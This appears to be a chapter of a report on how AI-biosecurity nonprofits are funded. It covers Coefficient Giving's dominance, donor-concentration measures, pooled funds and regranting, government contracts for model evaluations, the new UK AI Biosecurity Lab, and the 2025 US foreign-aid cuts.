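### From Open Philanthropy to Coefficient Giving

When Berger shared the 2024 decision, he called the heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and said he would speed up plans to work with other donors. Habryka doubted that this would make grantees much safer. He expected Open Philanthropy's staff to keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation even when spending someone else's money, and he advised any very large new donor to set up a separate institution. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of alternative funders and said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

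The organization became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) says that for most of its history it had worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many outsiders still thought the two were the same. Its leaders began debating a new name in February 2025, and that year the team that works with other donors grew from two people to ten.

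The change has probably done less for biosecurity than for global health. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $300 million on Coefficient Giving's advice over about two years, mostly to global health. Good Ventures is also giving more. Coefficient Giving described it in March 2026 as eager to accelerate, and *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization was on track to give away $2 billion that year. Good Ventures could therefore still provide most of the total even if outside donations grow quickly.

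Grantees may also find it harder to notice a narrowing. Open Philanthropy kept a central database of grants, where anyone could check when it had last funded a topic. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now presents its own selection of featured grants. The old database was also increasingly incomplete, because it generally left out grants that other donors made on the organization's advice.

Berger wrote in his March 2026 letter that working with more donors would naturally tempt Coefficient Giving to be cautious, and that he wanted to resist this. He told Smith that being seen as weird was a drawback, but that philanthropy was the right source of money for causes with strong ethical arguments and little popular support. The interview mentions shrimp welfare as one cause that Coefficient Giving supports. Since the October 2025 update did not reopen that area, a donor other than Good Ventures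 may be paying for it.

In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna name deadly pandemics among the threats they want to prepare for and promise to keep giving "until we've moved the last dollar out the door." They plan to spend nearly all of their wealth within their lifetimes, so biosecurity groups will eventually have to replace Good Ventures as a funder even if it never narrows its giving again.

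## Several donors, pooled funds and regranting

The usual advice to an organization that depends on one donor is to find several more, but this works only if the new donors' money comes from a different source. In biosecurity it sometimes doesn't, because some intermediaries that make grants in the field get money from Coefficient Giving.

### Counting independent donors

An organization can measure its dependence on a few donors by squaring each donor's share of its income, adding the squares and dividing one by the total. The result is the number of equal donors that would leave it just as dependent. An organization with four donors who each give a quarter of its income scores 4, and one with a single donor scores 1. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

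If an organization's four donors give 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of its income, the squares of those shares add up to 0.42 (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), so it has about 2.4 effective donors. But if the 20% donor and one of the 10% donors are intermediaries passing on money from the same fortune as the 60%, that fortune supplies 90% of the income and one other donor supplies 10%. The squares then add up to 0.82, and the organization has only about 1.2 effective donors, although its annual report would still list four.

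According to the 2024 estimate of biosecurity philanthropy, Open Philanthropy gave 70% of the money from the four specialist funders. Even if the other three were fully independent and gave equal amounts, the field as a whole had only about 1.9 effective donors. That figure has probably fallen as Coefficient Giving's grants have grown.

The same calculation is harder for a single organization, because outsiders rarely see all its income. Open Philanthropy recommended the $3.43 million for SecureBio's outbreak detection in February 2025, and Good Ventures lists the grant on its website, so the source is clear. In the same year, Jaan Tallinn was to give SecureBio $754,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Based on those two grants alone, SecureBio had about 1.4 effective donors. Including its European contract and smaller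 grants would raise that number. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio General Support* records another $4 million over three years, which would lower the number if the grant periods overlapped.

The measure doesn't account for timing or restrictions. A group with one donor and a signed five-year grant may be safer than a group with four donors who decide each year whether to give again. A group with restricted grants should probably repeat the calculation for its general operating support alone, since that is the money it can move when another source fails. The measure also counts two fortunes as independent even if both consist of shares in AI companies and would lose value at the same time.

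### Pooled funds

An organization can lose a donor because the money runs out or because whoever chooses the grants loses interest. A *pooled fund*, in which one team makes grants from several donors' money, protects grantees much better against the first risk than the second.

Longview Philanthropy opened its *Emerging Challenges Fund* in August 2022 to let any donor support work on extreme risks from technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. More than 2,000 people contributed, and the fund could probably have survived the loss of almost any of them. But Longview decided to close it in 2026, with one last grant round for donations that arrived by the end of September, and its grantees will lose all of these donors at once. The fund had granted just over $3.5 million in about four years, so the closure is a small loss to the field, and the total shows how little money even 2,000 donors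 may bring if none is very rich.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a similar fund. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* puts that year's grants at $1.67 million, shared among ten grantees working on nuclear weapons, biosecurity, AI and other risks. Its members' donations have sometimes had a larger effect than these sums suggest. *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, also from Founders Pledge, records that members helped launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). IBBIS now hosts much of the work on common standards for DNA screening.

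Sentinel Bio, which works only on pandemic risks, pools money from philanthropists in Asia, Europe and North America, who have no influence over its grants. It also advises donors who want to give directly. On its advice, one gave $1,076,000 in general support to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. Shortly before launching, Sentinel Bio signed NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024), an agreement to consider biosecurity when funding research.

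In 2026 Sentinel Bio supported more than policy groups. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* lists a grant to Fourth Eon Bio for tools that screen DNA for what it does as well as for resemblance to known pathogens. Sentinel Bio also incubated BioTrust, a startup that helps AI companies check who their users are. The newsletter gives no amounts. Sentinel Bio describes its donors by continent, not by name, so a grantee would have to ask whether it already depends on one of them.

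Coefficient Giving has by far the largest fund. Outside donors can add money to it and let the staff choose the grants. Donors who plan to give more than $250,000 a year can instead ask for a list of suggestions and choose for themselves.

Coefficient Giving's best evidence that a pool can bring in new money is the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which works on lead poisoning. It reports that philanthropic spending on lead had been only $10 million to $15 million a year. Twelve partners then committed more than $125 million. One of them had independently decided to work on lead and suggested the pool, so donor interest came before the fund. Biosecurity has no comparable success yet, and most of the outside money Coefficient Giving has attracted went to global health. For now, an AI-biosecurity organization should probably treat a grant from the biosecurity fund as money from Good Ventures unless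 it learns otherwise.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, many people advise a single donor, Tallinn, who funds nearly all its grants. His fortune is separate from Moskovitz and Tuna's. In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million in grants.

Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, took part that year. For every applicant, each recommender estimated how much good each additional dollar would do as the grant grew. Tallinn made similar estimates of how much he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software used these figures to simulate different ways of dividing the money, and the recommenders revised their estimates as they talked. Tallinn could still adjust the final amounts.

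The recommenders were divided into a main group of six and two other groups, which focused on fairness and freedom. An applicant did not have to persuade all three. The main group recommended all of SecureBio's $754,000 and all but $77,000 of the $1.5 million that SecureDNA, a DNA-screening project, was to receive. Both awards were for general support.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the 89 organizations in the round, puts biosecurity's share at 7%, which would be about $2.4 million, against 86% for AI. Nearly all the biosecurity money goes to SecureBio and SecureDNA, and SecureBio is the receiving charity for both. Tallinn's money is therefore a real help to one part of AI-biosecurity work, but it reaches few organizations. This funding could also shrink quickly, because the twelve recommenders would have nothing to distribute if Tallinn stopped giving.

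More than a quarter of the 2025 total came as matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Applicants that accepted a pledge got a higher score. The pledges encourage organizations to look for more donors, but organizations can't count them as assured income when they calculate their runway. Neither SecureBio nor SecureDNA took any of its award as a matching pledge.

### Regranting

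*Regranting* means giving money to an intermediary or an individual who chooses the final recipients. The FTX Future Fund did this on a large scale. The closest current equivalent is a group of "speculators", chosen by Tallinn or one of his fund's advisers, who approve small early grants. Some of them stay anonymous. Most successful applicants get this money within a month, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whereas a full round takes six to eight months. In 2025, SecureBio received an early grant of $20,000 and SecureDNA received one of $80,000.

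Organizations also regrant. In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a grant to Blueprint Biosecurity "for grantmaking", which may matter a good deal to groups that work on detecting outbreaks. In its call for proposals that spring, Coefficient Giving warned that it was much less likely to fund several subjects outside its core priorities. These included far-UVC, which Blueprint works on, and sequencing to detect unknown pathogens, which SecureBio's early-warning program does. By July Blueprint had opened its first call for proposals, on methods for detecting any biological threat without knowing in advance what to look for.

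If Coefficient Giving's grant pays for that call, which seems likely but isn't confirmed, Good Ventures' money is reaching detection through another team after Coefficient Giving's own staff gave the subject a lower priority. If a group gets half its income from Coefficient Giving, a quarter from a regrantor that Good Ventures finances and a quarter from Tallinn, it has 1.6 effective donors counted by fortune and about 2.7 counted by who chooses the grants.

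The higher figure is somewhat too favorable, because Good Ventures could stop financing the regrantor. Moskovitz came to expect people to blame him even for an independent grantmaker's choices, so a regrantor that funds something he strongly dislikes may not get another grant.

Regranting does relieve a shortage of staff time. Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote around September 2026 that staff time, not money, was the main limit on the team's impact. Blueprint's staff can read proposals that Coefficient Giving's staff would never have time to read.

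Regranting also makes a field appear to have more donors than it has. According to the July newsletter, researchers working on AI and biology could get small grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organization that Coefficient Giving supports. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a directory of grantmakers, warns that its tables may count some money twice, such as Coefficient Giving's donations to BlueDot, but says this barely changes the totals. That is probably right for the field, but for a small project supported by both organizations, the money counted twice could be its whole budget.

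### Foundations from outside the field

The Hewlett Foundation's $3.4 million grant of September 2026 is new money, from an old technology fortune with no connection to Good Ventures. It pays for a study that could embarrass other funders. AI companies and governments judge biological risk largely by how models score on standardized tests called benchmarks. Stephen Turner, who heads the study, says there has been little research on whether those scores predict what a person can do with a model's help.

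His team plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields and randomly assign each to use either a leading AI model or an ordinary web search. The students will write or correct instructions for laboratory procedures. Signature Science, a company working with the university, will score the instructions and try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the organisms will be harmless. The team will also test whether it can remove dangerous knowledge from a model without damaging its useful abilities, according to the UVA School of Data Science.

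If high test scores turned out to predict little, funders might have to rethink some of the tests they have paid for. An independent foundation has less reason to mind that than a funder that has built its strategy on such tests. This is one of the better reasons to want Hewlett in the field, though in 2026 Coefficient Giving also invited proposals for experiments on what people can do with AI.

Hewlett can't replace Coefficient Giving. Its grant funds one project at one university and is about 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave to biosecurity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Hewlett also tends to leave a field after some years, as it did with nuclear security.

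Other large sums have gone to related work. MacArthur Foundation's *Sentinel Awarded $100 Million to Prevent Pandemics* announces that Sentinel, an outbreak-surveillance project with no connection to Sentinel Bio, won a competition. A new $500 million fund called Intercept, which was hiring its first senior staff in July 2026, aims to end respiratory infections. Either might eventually support better outbreak detection or cleaner indoor air, but neither has an obvious reason to test AI models or write rules for DNA sellers. A group that has just lost a funder also can't count on winning a competition like MacArthur's, which chose one winner from five finalists.

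### The case for more AI safety funders

Coefficient Giving has itself argued that its fields need other donors, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025 under its old name. The paper is mainly about AI safety, though it opens with AI models that outperform experts on virology tasks. It claims that outside donors who take Coefficient Giving's advice can usually find grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spends on AI safety.

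The claim is more plausible than it sounds because Good Ventures declines some good proposals for reasons of its own, and other donors can still fund the best of them. Coefficient Giving cites some conservative groups working on AI policy as examples. But it doesn't publish the calculation behind the estimate, and it was recruiting donors to advise at the time.

Coefficient Giving also argues that a policy group's influence depends on who funds the group. Conservative groups benefit from having recognizably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European donors. For this reason, Coefficient Giving usually advises AI safety donors individually instead of pooling their money. It was advising more than 20 of them in October 2025.

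This argument applies equally to biosecurity policy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank in Washington, helped organize an open letter in 2026 that urged Congress to require screening of DNA orders. The heads of major AI companies signed it. Tallinn's fund had recommended $777,000 in general support for the think tank in 2025. The think tank would probably have been less persuasive to Republicans if it had relied mostly on Moskovitz.

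Many leading grantees also want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their income. If a group limits Good Ventures to half, each new dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. With a 40% limit, it can accept about 67 cents more. Coefficient Giving presents this as an informal match that should attract donors. But when an outside donor who gave $500,000 leaves, a group that keeps the limit at half must also turn down $500,000 from Good Ventures, and so loses $1 million. A sensible group would relax the limit for a year, but it would then depend more on Good Ventures just when it has the fewest alternatives.

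Coefficient Giving admits that it makes mistakes and gives a specific example, which makes the admission more convincing. It was slow to recognize that technical safety research had become more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been funding some of it. In a field with one large funder, researchers have to wait for that funder to notice its own mistakes.

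The remaining argument, that AI safety gets too little money, is now weaker. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on limiting climate change ($9 billion to $15 billion in 2023) as on AI safety, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. By about September 2026, Coefficient Giving alone was on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. Most of it appears to come from Good Ventures, which was expected to provide about $1 billion for AI work in 2026, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The total shortage has therefore eased, though AI safety may well have become more dependent on one fortune.

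### What more donors cost

An organization that raises $3 million from one funder might spend 100 hours a year on the proposal, calls and reports. If it raised the same amount from ten funders at 60 hours each, it would spend 600 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. A team of six would lose a serious amount of research time.

Funders vary in what they ask for. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving first asked for a statement of at most 500 words, and only selected applicants went on to an investigation lasting one to two months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund requires a new application for each round and changes its recommenders, so an applicant funded last year may not be funded again.

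Grants from new donors also tend to be smaller. Founders Pledge's fund gave an average of $167,000 per grantee in 2025. SecureBio would need about 20 such grants to replace its $3.43 million for outbreak detection, twice as many as the fund made that year across all subjects. New donors aren't always more restrictive. Tallinn mostly gives general support, but Hewlett's grant pays for a single study, as did most of the money that entered nuclear security after MacArthur left.

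The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a small DNA-screening group hosted by IBBIS, shows how these problems can combine. It brings together more than 30 organizations to agree on which DNA sequences sellers should treat as dangerous, and by 2026 it had classified more than 1.1 million sequences. Members pay more than $100,000 a year in fees, Sentinel Bio matches the fees with a grant, and Founders Pledge has supported IBBIS's core costs, according to *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors can pledge money to projects.

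That looks like healthy diversification for a team of about four, but the matching grant depends on the fees. If several members left, the consortium could lose their fees and some of Sentinel Bio's money too. The consortium also says members sometimes pay late. It had enough money to last until December 2026 and was asking for $162,500 to keep going through 2027, or $539,800 to have standards ready by the middle of that year, when it expected them to be needed for new screening rules. It had prepared three budgets and also posted the request on a second platform. The Manifund page showed no bids, though donors may have answered privately. The amount requested is tiny next to Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants that year.

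Donors who copy one another's judgment are harder to count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists further grants that other donors could make. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who now leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, was one of the two outside reviewers of Founders Pledge's guide to biological risks. Coefficient Giving helped pay Longview's early running costs and refers donors to Longview's funds. One of the DNA consortium's moderators was moving to Sentinel Bio, which had already helped write a strategy that named the consortium as a key organization.

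Much of this is ordinary expertise in a small field. A donor with $300,000 to give can't investigate 40 organizations and would be foolish to ignore people who have. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that new donors can correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots only if they don't let it make their decisions. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder.

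Donors who follow the same adviser still protect a grantee if one of them loses its money, because the others can keep paying. They offer much less protection if the adviser changes its mind about the grantee or its subject. An organization can find out whether its donors share an adviser by asking each one whom it consulted before making the grant.

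## Government grants and contracts as a replacement

Governments are probably the most independent funders an AI-biosecurity organization can add. Their money comes from taxes, so it does not depend on Good Ventures' fortune or on the advisers that private donors share. But governments attach conditions that foundations rarely impose, and many of these are hardest on small organizations.

### The kinds of public award

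US law classifies federal awards by what the government wants in return. A *grant* supports work that serves a public purpose, and officials mostly leave the recipient to do it. A *cooperative agreement* has the same aim, but officials are substantially involved in the work, for example by approving each stage before the next begins. The US State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* (2026) used this form to offer $4 million for safeguards against the misuse of AI models in chemistry and biology.

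A *contract* buys something for the government's own use. Some contracts fix the price in advance, so the supplier bears any overrun, while others reimburse the supplier's costs. The US government agreed to reimburse Genomic Labs, a company in Bristol, under a $3.49 million contract because nobody could define the costs in advance, according to SAM Daily (2025), a digest of federal notices.

Some US agencies can also sign a research agreement that the law calls an "other transaction". Most of the standard contracting rules don't apply to it, so the two sides can negotiate their own terms on payment, ownership and publication. Congress allowed these agreements to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. A small nonprofit may get better terms this way, but it will need a lawyer who knows what to ask for.

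Foundations can choose a grantee directly, while governments usually have to hold a competition. Applicants to the State Department had two months to complete five templates, covering the proposal, budget, budget justification, key staff and performance indicators. Applicants to Coefficient Giving's 2026 call began with only a 500-word statement.

### Payment after the work

Foundations usually pay before the work begins, whereas contractors usually bill after doing it. US grant rules allow advances to recipients with adequate financial systems, but an agency can insist on reimbursing costs afterward, which is how British government grants usually work.

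Suppose a nonprofit spends $100,000 a month on a government project, bills at the end of each month and receives the money 90 days later. If the project starts in January, the first payment arrives around the end of April, when the nonprofit has spent $400,000. From then on, each payment covers about one month of new spending, so the nonprofit has between $300,000 and $400,000 in unreimbursed spending until the project ends. If it borrows an average of $350,000 at 8% to cover this, it pays $28,000 a year in interest, which US rules generally don't let it charge to the project.

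A US agency normally has 30 days to pay a contractor's correct invoice and owes interest after that. If the agency finds a mistake, it can return the invoice, and the 30 days start again. The DNA-screening consortium that was asking donors for $162,500 to get through 2027 could not have covered the costs of a project even half the size of the one in the example while waiting to be paid.

An organization needs reserves before it can take on much public work, and those reserves usually come from general operating support. An organization that has just lost its main donor is therefore badly placed to replace that funding with government contracts, even if it wins them.

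The nonprofit loses less money on overheads, but it never gets that money back. An American nonprofit without a negotiated overhead rate can charge a federal grant up to 15% of most direct costs to cover overheads. If a project has $1 million in direct costs and $250,000 in rent, accounting and management costs, the nonprofit recovers at most $150,000 and has to find at least $100,000 elsewhere. It can negotiate a higher rate if it has good enough accounts to justify one.

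A nonprofit that takes government money also has to prove how it spent it. An American nonprofit that spends $1 million or more of federal awards in a year needs a special audit of them. Subcontractors have paperwork too. NHLBI (2025), the US heart and lung institute, describes a community program on lung disease that asks applicants how they will protect and destroy their data, and attaches an appendix of government-contract requirements.

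### Secrecy, lobbying and cancellation

Classified work needs cleared staff and often a cleared building. For an American organization to get clearance, a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor its application. In general, only US citizens can get a personal clearance, which is awkward for groups that recruit AI researchers from many countries.

Governments may also restrict publication of unclassified work. The European Commission contract that SecureBio shares was part of a larger tender on AI safety. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". This is reasonable because developers could train their models on published test questions and an attacker might learn from them. But it also means outside researchers can't check the tests, and a nonprofit can't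 use them to build its reputation with donors.

A US recipient can't charge lobbying to a federal award. It may still lobby with other money, within the limits tax law sets for charities, but it has to keep accounts that show which money paid for the lobbying. Keeping these accounts may be hard for a think tank whose three staff each do a mix of research, advocacy and contract work.

A US agency can also end most contracts for its own convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. It pays for the work already done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for the remaining months of the contract. Grants used to offer somewhat more protection, but in August 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to write similar terms into discretionary grants. Agencies had already canceled many awards that year. An organization should probably count a public award toward its runway only for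 the period it could survive a cancellation, not for the full length of the agreement.

### What governments have bought

In AI-biosecurity work, governments have most clearly become customers for model testing. In August 2025, the US standards agency NIST chose five suppliers to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, according to its *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). They were SecureBio, Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group and Signature Science, the company that will score instructions in the Hewlett-funded study. The work is for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI.

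NIST set a total ceiling of $3 million for a year, with four possible one-year extensions. But each supplier has only a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future orders without obliging NIST to place any. By December 2025, SecureBio had received one order, for $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling, according to *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* on Federal Compass, a site that tracks federal contracts. Open Philanthropy's $4 million in general support came to about $1.3 million a year, four times the value of that order.

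SecureBio's European contract, its second major government contract for biological tests, is also modest. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* announces that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, leads the work. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, gives the budget for this part of the tender as €1.8 million. At least six organizations share the work over three years, so an equal split would give each about €100,000 a year.

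Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced AI models and pays for outside help. Its known biology contracts have mostly gone to suppliers other than biosecurity nonprofits. Deloitte won £400,000 in July 2024 to build automated tests, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). In February 2025 it won another £950,000 for tests and expert grading in chemistry and biology, and expected to pass about 9% to a subcontractor for laboratory studies, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025).

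AISI has also paid for experiments on people. Imperial College Projects, a university company, received £210,281 for a trial of whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts, according to Stotles' *Human Uplift Studies*. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, won £5 million in August 2025. DSIT (2025) expected it to recruit for about 20 studies of how much AI improves human performance, averaging 200 participants each, and another 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people.

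In July 2025 AISI awarded one of its largest known contracts to a nonprofit, the British arm of the research group Rethink Priorities, to study AI models' abilities in hacking and acting autonomously. The contract was worth an estimated £2.5 million and up to £5 million, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). The upper figure is close to the group's core budget for 2026, but the money can't replace the funding for invertebrate research that the group lost when Good Ventures narrowed its giving. RAND Europe, another nonprofit, got £348,959 to develop ways of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure.

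AISI's selection criteria may have affected who won. According to the notices, price was the only criterion for both Deloitte contracts. For the contract that Rethink Priorities won against 17 other bidders, quality counted for 70% and price for 20%. Three contracts are too few to establish a pattern, but a small group of specialists will usually have a better chance when the buyer weighs expertise than when it picks the cheapest acceptable bid.

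AISI can also reach small groups through grants. In October 2024 it hired the firm Smarter Society, under a five-month contract worth £2.3 million, to administer a fund for outside evaluations (AISI, 2025). That sum presumably included the money for the evaluators. In 2025 it ran its own Challenge Fund, which offers grants to researchers worldwide who work on AISI's priorities.

Governments spend far more on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines and treatments, but much of the money goes to large suppliers. Battelle (2026) announced that it was the only winner of a US defense contract to help reduce biological threats abroad, worth $52.9 million at first and up to $93.3 million. Battelle is a nonprofit, but it is a huge research contractor that has little in common with SecureBio. Even Battelle can't count on the full amount, because the Pentagon committed only $9.5 million at signing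 for work that may last until January 2031, according to Defense Daily's *Contract Award Battelle Memorial Institute*.

### What they seldom buy

Governments pay for some policy work. The products the State Department was willing to fund in 2026 included codes of ethics and international workshops as well as software, according to Govly's *Safeguards Development for AI-Enabled Chemical and Biological Molecular Models* (2026). The department does not appear to have announced who won the funding.

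A ministry seems unlikely to hire an outside group to argue that the ministry's own rules are too weak. Public research councils sometimes fund professors who reach that conclusion, and national auditors reach it as part of their job, but neither is a dependable source of income for a biosecurity think tank. Federal awards also can't be used to pay for lobbying, which rules out campaigns like the 2026 open letter that urged Congress to require DNA screening.

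Governments also have little reason to pay for public work on matters they would rather keep secret. Suppose a nonprofit finds that a widely used model can help a novice make a pathogen, and that officials have known for months. The officials may have good reasons to keep quiet while the developer fixes the model. But if they paid for the test, the contract probably lets them decide whether the public learns of the delay. Even without such a clause, a group that hopes to renew its contract may hesitate to embarrass the government, just as grantees may have avoided subjects that Moskovitz disliked.

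These gaps affect the other work too, because someone has to persuade governments to become customers. A policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, for example, urges the US government to pay for better nationwide monitoring of wastewater and air. If private donors stopped supporting groups that make such proposals, companies and nonprofits that sell detection services might eventually have fewer contracts to bid for.

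### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24, 2026, four days before its annual Budget. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organization. This claim is true only if "dedicated" excludes groups such as SecureBio that also do other work.

The lab's £100 million comes from a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The other £65 million is for surveillance of biological threats and for vaccines and treatments against priority pathogens, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The same package gives AISI another £120 million.

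At first, the lab will use AI to detect new biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. It will work with Britain's public health, animal health and defence laboratories, and advise the medicines regulator on AI-designed drugs. The government has also announced £1 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, which the lab is supposed to support.

Together, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million of in-kind support in credits, model access and technical help. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and try to provide access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will contribute its models and expertise. Only the government promised cash, although its contribution has the same face value as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

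The lab will be an independent nonprofit, unlike AISI, which is part of a government department, so it should be able to accept donations and may have more freedom over pay. The Cabinet Office wants it to move with the speed and focus of an AI company. A scientific committee will advise it. But formal independence won't protect the lab much if the government remains its only funder and loses interest.

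The Cabinet Office named no director or site for the lab and, as Stan pointed out, gave no start date or period for the £100 million. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the Budget contained more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The government does not appear to have settled the open questions about the lab by early December.

The unstated spending period greatly affects how many people the lab could employ. At £150,000 a year per employee, including equipment and overheads, £100 million would fund about 220 people for three years or about 67 for ten. The government may also release the money in stages. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, first gave about £8 million to each of two new AI research labs and planned to release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026.

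### Whether the lab will fund nonprofits or hire their staff

The government has not said that the lab will make grants. The Cabinet Office lists public bodies, universities, companies and AI developers as partners. It mentions the "third sector", the British term for charities and similar groups, only as a source of members for the advisory committee. Universities may well get joint projects, but independent nonprofits have little reason yet to expect funding.

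The lab intends to attract leading technical people from industry and universities, but many people who understand both AI and biology already work for nonprofits or depend on the same donors. SecureBio's outbreak-detection team, for instance, has the skills the lab needs first. If the lab hires one person from a group of four, that group can lose a quarter of its capacity.

The lab may also compete for donors, since the Cabinet Office intends it to have "both public and philanthropic funding". A wealthy donor who is new to the field might well prefer a national laboratory with famous partners to a small charity that needs money for rent. For AI-biosecurity organizations, this competition could be a greater threat than losing staff.

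AISI employs its own researchers and still buys tests and studies from outsiders, so the lab might do the same once it has a director and a budget. If a major donor left the field, specialists who lost their jobs would then have somewhere else to work. That could prevent some of the brain drain that Toma feared in nuclear security, even if their former employers closed. It would help less with policy advice or DNA screening, since the lab does not plan to start with either.

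So far, the lab looks more like a competitor than a funder. A published grants budget or a call for outside bids would be a good reason to reconsider.

### Security as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Protection from pandemics fits this definition well. Suppose an early-warning system costs £10 million a year and is worth £1 a year to each of Britain's nearly 70 million people. The system is worth having, but each person would gain by letting others pay. A state can tax them all to fund it, whereas a private company would struggle to sell it and a charity can provide it only while some donor is willing to cover everyone else's share.

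States also have more legitimate authority over security than private donors, and they can make rules as well as pay for research. A UK minister accepted in principle that security is the state's duty, writing in the foreword to the government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) that the "first priority of any Government is keeping the public safe". On this view, donors should at most pay for early experiments, and the state should take over whatever works.

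Preventing a pandemic benefits the whole world, but each government answers to its own voters. Suppose a system costs $50 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm worldwide. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people and about 3% of its economy, so its own share of the benefit might be $8 million to $30 million. Britain would therefore spend more than it gained by building the system alone, even though the worldwide benefit is 20 times the cost. Governments can share the cost through treaties, but the tiny budget of the unit supporting the Biological Weapons Convention suggests how reluctant they are to pay. A donor who cares about people everywhere doesn't have this problem, because they count the benefit to every country.

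Governments are also sometimes a source of the risk. States ran the largest biological weapons programs in history, and government laboratories can have accidents. If the government paid for all biosecurity work, nobody would have both the money and the independence to investigate the government. This is the best reason to keep some private funding even where governments spend generously.

The main new money for nuclear work after MacArthur's exit came from other foundations and private donors. This offers little encouragement to donors who may hope that leaving will force the state to do its duty. Political attention to biological threats also tends to fade after several quiet years, as Olsiewski observed at Sloan, so a government may neglect the work just when a donor thinks it is safe to leave.

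Even a government that fully accepts its duty can choose who does the work. It can build its own laboratory or hire a firm such as Deloitte. Either option may protect the public just as well, but neither replaces the income of a nonprofit that has lost its main donor.

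## What the 2025 cuts to US biosecurity and global health security funding showed

The United States is the largest government donor to global health. In 2025 it suddenly stopped paying for much of its work against outbreaks abroad and cut vaccine and pathogen research at home. The government kept funding other health programs, so it narrowed its support rather than ending it, even though USAID, which had signed thousands of the canceled awards, closed.

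### The end of USAID's outbreak programs

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered a 90-day review of foreign aid. His administration then froze payments, even for work already under way. On February 4 the State Department exempted some outbreak work, but recipients struggled to get permission to restart and then to get paid, according to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet from the health-policy research group KFF. Enrich, a USAID health official who was trying to implement the exemptions for lifesaving aid, told a Senate roundtable that by March 2 his bureau could not use them at all. USAID had about 50 people supporting outbreak response abroad when Trump took office, and six a few weeks later.

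By late February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had decided to eliminate about 92% of USAID's grants by value, as MPR News' *The Trump administration kills nearly all USAID programs* (2025) reported. KFF's *Analysis of USAID’s Active and Terminated Awards List* (2025) found that the administration had canceled 615 of the 770 health awards on the list it sent to Congress. The canceled awards included projects to strengthen disease detection around the world. They also included $12.7 billion that USAID had not yet committed, though that sum may be too high because some award values seem to include money that Congress had not yet provided.

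The administration set out its reasons most fully that September, in its *America First Global Health Strategy Report* (2025). It argued that the nonprofits receiving much of the money had "perverse incentives to self-perpetuate" and little reason to hand their work over to local governments. The complaint has some merit, since three administrations had planned such a handover and made very little progress. But the freeze gave local governments no time to prepare, whereas MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees almost three years.

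### Cuts at home

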